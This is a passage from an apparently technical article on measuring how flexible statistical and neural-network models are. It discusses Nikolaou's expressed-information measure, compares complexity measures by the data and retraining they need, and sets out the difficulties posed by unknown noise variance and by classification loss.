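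In his main example, a neural network with 512 hidden units fitted all the noisy labels, and more data did not make the memorised noise harmless. As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 cases, the network's excess error rate rose from 5.1% to 7.5% and its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. A random forest also fitted the labels, but its expressed information fell towards zero.

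Unlike emergent degrees of freedom, expressed information can help to choose a model without test labels. Nikolaou splits the training data into two halves, trains a model on each, and counts how often the two models disagree on unlabelled inputs. He tried this on 15 real data sets with artificial label noise, choosing among six flexible models, one of them a neural network. The chosen model's error rate was on average 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's. The gap was 0.56 points with five-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computation, and 1.36 points with a single validation set.

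The method fails when the candidates include rigid models. With 19 candidates, some rigid and some not, its average shortfall was 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for cross-validation. A rigid model hardly changes between training sets, so it expresses little noise even if it is badly wrong. The intrinsic degrees of freedom have the same limitation, since neither measure includes bias.

### Obstacles to measuring large networks

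These measures require different data and different amounts of retraining:

| Measure | What goes in | Labels for new cases | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent degrees of freedom | Training error, test error, σ² | Yes, or cross-validation | None with a test set |
| Intrinsic degrees of freedom | Training inputs, new inputs, artificial noise | No | One per draw of noise |
| Label flipping | Training data | No | About 1,000 |
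| Effective parameters | Gradients at every training step, new inputs | No | None |
| Hessian rank | Trained parameters, inputs | No | None |
| Local learning coefficient | Trained parameters, training data | No | None, but many sampling steps |
| Effective degree | Trained network, pairs of inputs | No | None |
| Expressed information | Training data, new inputs | No | Two, on half the data each |

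Retraining takes a lot of computation. Label flipping takes about 1,000 fits when each one flips 10% of the labels. Zhou and Landsittel flipped one label at a time and needed 20,000 fits for a single data set of 200 observations. Even one extra run on noise doubles the computation needed to train a large network. If a company has released a pretrained network, outside researchers usually can't repeat the pretraining. They can repeat only their own further training, so the result describes only that step.

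The unknown noise variance is especially problematic for tasks that networks do well. A clear photograph almost determines its label, so σ² is close to zero and even a small gap is large relative to it. If σ² is 0.01, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.90n emergent degrees of freedom and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.81n. A very accurate network could have a count close to its ceiling, and that count would depend heavily on an estimate of σ² that nobody can check well.

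Classification raises a further problem, because random-X degrees of freedom are defined for squared error with constant noise variance. A researcher could code the two classes as 0 and 1, but the noise variance at each input is then μ(1 − μ), where μ is the probability of a 1 at that input, so no single σ² describes all the inputs.

More variance can lower a classifier's error rate, which is impossible for squared error if the bias stays the same. Suppose that the correct class at some input has probability 0.8. Nikolaou's formula for two classes gives an excess error rate of 0.6 times the probability that the model predicts the other class. If the model usually predicts correctly but switches in 10% of training sets, the excess is 0.06, and switching in 30% raises it to 0.18. If the model is usually wrong, the same increase in switching lowers the excess from 0.54 to 0.42.

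Another option is to keep the matching idea but use logistic regression as the reference family, with the log-likelihood as the loss. However, the gap of a logistic regression depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so the reference would then depend on the true coefficients. Also, when labels are random and balanced, a large logistic regression can separate the two classes perfectly once it has more than about half as many features as observations. Its estimated coefficients are then infinite, so the scale would end near n/2 instead of near n.
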